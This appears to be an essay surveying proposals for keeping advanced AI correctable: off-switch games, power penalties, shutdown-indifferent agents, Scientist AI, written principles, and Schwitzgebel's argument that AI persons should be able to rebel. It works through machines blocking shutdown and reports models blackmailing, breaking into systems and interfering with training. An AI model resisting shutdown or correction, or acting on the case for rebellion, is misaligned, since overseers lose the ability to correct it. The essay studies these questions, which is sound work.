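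Researchers have begun to test guardrails against physical dangers. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses a world model of the type LeCun favours, which predicts abstract features of a scene rather than every pixel. It converts these predictions into a robot's likely movements, adds a margin for error, and checks them against physical safety constraints before accepting a plan. This is a sensible way to stop a robot from hitting someone, but subservience is much harder to enforce because its limits cannot be defined as a region of space.

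*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that language model agents did not become steadily safer as predictions played a larger role in their decisions. Using predictions to restrict an agent's actions sometimes improved safety, depending on the model and the environment, but it needed much more computing and could reduce the number of tasks completed.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

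Russell would rather have the machine aim to satisfy people's preferences than give it a fixed objective. It would start out unsure what those preferences were and learn about them from how people behaved. If someone reached for the off-switch, the machine would treat that as evidence that it was about to do something they didn't want.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) worked out when such a machine would leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also defer, which means announcing its plan and waiting for a person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

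Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 0.3 chance of being worth −15. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−15) = 2.5

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the action is good, she will allow it when it is worth 10 and stop it when it is worth −15, so deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot therefore defers, although no rule requires it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action will turn out well or badly.

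Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, she stops some good actions and allows some bad ones, and deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−15) × e = 7 − 11.5e

This falls below 2.5 when e is above about 0.39, and the robot then does better, by its own estimate, to act alone. Sometimes it should act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

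The robot also tolerates fewer mistakes from the person as it grows more confident. If it thinks the action has a 0.99 chance of being good, instead of 0.7, acting at once is worth 9.75 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.05e. The robot then acts alone if the person errs more than about 1.5% of the time. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by deferring and loses something if there is any chance that the person will err.

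A happiness maximiser could also be uncertain about which policies would make people happy. But it would treat any choice that reduced happiness as a mistake. Suppose the residents veto a plan for secret rule because they want to govern themselves, even if that makes them less happy. Russell's machine would learn that they value self-government, whereas the happiness maximiser would conclude that they had made a mistake. After enough such mistakes, it would stop consulting them.

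Making a machine as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with almost no information about what people want can't tell which plans to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what people want another way, and only then decide whether to act.

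Even a perfectly rational person may not know what the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant with some code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, while the assistant knows only which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

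| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses the person in this case even though its goal is exactly the same as hers.

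One remedy is for the assistant to tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if it can tell her everything it has observed, it can safely leave the decision to her. But they also show that a little communication can make an assistant defer less than it would with none. A machine that ran a town would know far more than it could explain to the council, so its communication would often be limited in this way.

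These results are mathematical and concern one machine making one decision. They make a good case that a machine should not be too sure of its goal, but they don't show how to train a language model to have the right amount of doubt.

### Limited goals and penalties for power

LeCun pointed out that a coffee robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Engineers could therefore give machines only small tasks that end, such as opening one clinic by Friday, instead of an endless one like maximising happiness. However, a machine could still disable its off switch to make sure it finished. If engineers told it to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, it would have no need to take over the town, but a plan that included doing so would also be acceptable.

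The machine therefore needs some reason to prefer modest plans. Turner, who proved the theorems about power-seeking, also helped to develop a method called attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Besides its main task, the machine has a set of side goals, which can be random. It isn't meant to achieve them. It only estimates how well it could achieve each one after a particular action, and compares this with how well it could do if it did nothing:

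penalty = |Q₁(action) − Q₁(nothing)| + … + |Qₙ(action) − Qₙ(nothing)|

Here Q₁ is how well the machine could do at the first side goal, and n is the number of side goals. A machine that gains a lot of power becomes better at achieving almost any goal, so the penalty is large. The vertical bars mean that losses of ability count too, which discourages the machine from breaking things.

Suppose the town's machine has three side goals and could score 10 on each if it did nothing. The last column of the table shows each action's benefit minus half its penalty.

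| Action | Benefit to the task | Scores on side goals afterwards | Penalty | Benefit minus half the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a clinic | 5 | 11, 10, 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Seize the power station | 20 | 30, 28, 25 | 53 | −6.5 |

The machine opens the clinic. If the engineers had subtracted only a tenth of the penalty, seizing the power station would have scored 14.7 and the clinic 4.8. A large enough benefit can therefore outweigh this penalty too. But this penalty grows with the amount of power the machine would gain, unlike the coffee robot's fixed penalty, and nobody has to list the ways of gaining power.

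In the first experiments, agents in very simple worlds completed their tasks and avoided side effects that nobody had told them to avoid. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried the method in larger worlds based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020). They were surprised that a single random side goal was enough to prevent many side effects.

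*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) identifies three limits of the original method. The machine must work out how well it could pursue every side goal, the designers have no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, and the method guarantees no limit on how often the machine will do harm. A happiness maximiser raises a further difficulty, because making a whole town much happier means changing it a great deal. A penalty strong enough to prevent a takeover might also prevent most of the good the machine could do.

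### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to remove an AI's reason for resisting shutdown without giving it a smaller task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes Thornley's theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under six assumptions about how such an agent forms preferences and makes choices, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects if it keeps running, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects after shutdown.

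*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent stops. Such an agent prefers a good week to a bad week and a good year to a bad year, but has no preference between any week and any year.

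Suppose the town's machine will run for either a week, producing 5 units of happiness, or a year, producing 50. If it leaves its switch alone, the two outcomes are equally likely. If it blocks the switch, it loses 1 unit of happiness but has a 90% chance of running for the year.

| | If it runs for a week | If it runs for a year | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 50 | 27.5 |
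| Block the switch | 4 | 49 | 44.5 |

A happiness maximiser chooses by the last column, so it blocks the switch. Thornley's agent only compares outcomes of the same length, a week with a week and a year with a year. Blocking the switch is worse in both comparisons, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, agents like this maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

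Having no preference between two options is different from valuing them equally. If the machine valued every week and every year equally, it would also have to value a good year the same as a bad one. An agent with no preference between weeks and years can avoid this. Similarly, someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm offers a slightly higher salary.

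One drawback is that the machine won't use any resources to avoid being shut down by accident. If the only effect of a failing cooling fan would be to shut the machine down early, it has no reason to replace the fan, so people would have to maintain the machine. The machine might also build other machines that did resist shutdown. But it would have no reason to put effort into hiding them, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

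Thorstad argues that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make AI systems perform worse. He also doubts that such drastic changes are necessary. When he tells his dog to drop something disgusting, the dog obeys, although it would rather eat the thing. An agent might likewise prefer to carry on but stop when someone asks.

Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, by reducing an agent's reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. This teaches the agent to vary how long it runs while still pursuing its goal well at each length. These experiments show that such preferences are possible in a small system, but they are far from showing that the preferences would survive in an agent that runs a company. Even if they did, the proposal would only keep the machine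 from resisting shutdown. It could still manipulate or bully people to achieve more of its goal in the time it runs.

### A mother who cannot be dismissed

Hinton doubts that people can keep control of machines much cleverer than they are. He told a conference in August 2025 that the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Fortune, 2025). He proposes making AI care about people instead, by giving it something like maternal instincts.

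He also uses the argument for goal preservation to support the proposal. He said a caring machine clever enough to rewrite itself would usually keep its maternal instinct, because it would not want people to die. This is plausible, but a machine with a slightly mistaken idea of care would keep that mistake too.

LeCun called the proposal a simplified version of his own, with parental care as one of the guardrails. He said evolution gave people and many other animals instincts to protect their young, and that as a side effect they often look after helpless creatures of other species. A machine would not evolve these instincts, so engineers would have to build them in. Byrnes considers it an open question how they work even in people. A year later, Hinton had no design. Egan quotes him in August 2026 saying that we "have to figure out" how to make AI care about us more than it cares about itself,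 and that we might manage it "because we're still in control".

A caring machine in charge would still dominate people. A baby can summon its mother by crying, but she decides whether the cry means food or bedtime, and the baby influences her only because she cares. Hinton seems to recognise this. He says we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, and TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as saying that "you can't fire your mother". For republicans such as Pettit, being unable to dismiss whoever is in charge is exactly what is wrong with the arrangement.

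One attraction of the comparison is that a good mother, unlike a happiness maximiser, wants her children to manage without her, even if they would be happier at home. A machine with this wish would try to give people back their independence. But people might never catch up with a superintelligent machine the way children catch up with their parents.

Hinton's best defence is that the alternative is worse: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." If people are bound to lose control, they would be better off under a ruler that loves them. The other proposals assume that people can still keep control.

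### A scientist without goals

Bengio would avoid building agents where possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world. One part would form theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so the system could give several explanations their proper weight instead of confidently choosing one.

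A town council could ask such a system how a new clinic would affect people's happiness. It would give an estimate and do nothing else. It would have no reason to prefer that the council build the clinic, or to stop anyone from turning it off, so the council would keep its power.

But people can easily turn a good predictor into an agent. If a company writes software that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action that would make people happiest, then carries out that action, the combined system behaves much like a happiness maximiser. Companies have a strong incentive to do this because customers will pay more for a system that does the work than for one that describes it.

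Bengio and colleagues expect other people to build agents anyway, and suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail on those agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. Small risks could still add up over many actions, as they do for a machine that chooses at random from its best plans. People would also have to decide what counted as harm, which raises the problem of an incomplete list again.

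Bengio's proposal is a research plan, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue it. The mixed results for predictive guardrails on language-model agents are only an indirect warning, because those predictors did not follow his design.

### Written principles

Companies already use written principles to train language models. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and developers train it on the revised answers. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgements provide the reward for further training. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic explains its reasons at length and asks Claude not to undermine human oversight or help anyone seize power illegitimately.

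Principles in ordinary language can cover far more situations than a list of specific rules, such as rules about knives, because the model interprets them using what it has learned from human writing. But a model can understand a principle and not act on it. Newer Claude models hardly ever blackmail anyone in the old test, yet Claude Mythos 5 broke into real companies' systems during an exercise. Good principles can also conflict. When Claude Opus 4.6 openly interfered with training it objected to, it put its moral judgement above its overseers' decision.

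The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful about training for deference. *The Veto Variable* describes his argument that corrigibility may become stable if developers reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. A machine that wanted people to be able to correct it would help them find its remaining faults, and so become easier to correct over time. But the machine would first have to want this, and one that only wanted reward would behave the same way until it could get reward without deferring.

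Written principles have been tested much more than any of the other proposals, because hundreds of millions of people use models trained on them. The tests show that the principles change models' behaviour a good deal but do not make it reliable.

### Would it be fair to the machine?

All these proposals aim to keep people safe from the machine. The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, asks whether making the machine safe might wrong it. By "safe" he means that people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and by "aligned" that its goals match people's. He is concerned only with AI systems that are persons, meaning that they have a moral standing like ours, perhaps because they are conscious and can suffer and enjoy themselves.

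Schwitzgebel discusses Klara, the robot who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021). Klara is intelligent and affectionate, and wants nothing more than to serve the girl who owns her. Nobody in the story suffers because of this, and Klara ends up content in a junkyard. Schwitzgebel calls her creation an atrocity because her makers produced a slave who could not even want to be free.

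He argues that safe and aligned systems can't reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression, and that any system with a moral standing like ours ought to be able to do so. He concludes that no system with that standing should be safe and aligned.

The second premise rests on the value of self-respect. We think it matters that people recognise the worth of others, and Schwitzgebel finds it odd to make an exception for oneself. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and then realised that one of them was you, you would have no reason to think that only that passenger deserved no respect.

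Schwitzgebel thinks a robot could choose a life of service and still respect itself. His example is Cam, who has cleaned the student cafeteria at Schwitzgebel's university since the 1980s, and who spends his evenings reading and his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. A robot with a similar life would leave if its conditions became bad enough, and it wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because someone else wanted it, so it would be neither safe nor aligned in Schwitzgebel's sense.

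A happiness maximiser that was a person would be an extreme case of what Schwitzgebel objects to, because it would count everyone's happiness except its own. Hinton's motherly AIs, which would care about us more than about themselves, come close to it, and Thornley's agents would not mind when people ended their lives. Utilitarians may see nothing wrong with any of this if the machines are happy, and Schwitzgebel accepts that he and they will probably have to disagree.

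He seems right that a person should be able to object to bad treatment and refuse to put up with it. He also thinks every AI person must be ready to rebel violently if people oppress it badly enough, which is less clear. Laws could protect AI persons from abuse, as they protect children, who can't fight back either. But if people could repeal those laws whenever they liked, the machines would be at their mercy, much as the town would be at the mercy of its kind ruler.

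Engineers could avoid the problem by building only machines that are not persons. A Scientist AI might be such a machine if it was not conscious, but Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will know how to tell whether an AI is conscious within the next 20 years. He thinks people should not make an AI safe and aligned unless they know that it lacks a moral standing like ours. He thinks an exception could be reasonable in extreme cases, such as if all of humanity were at risk and only a safe, aligned superintelligence with that standing could save it.
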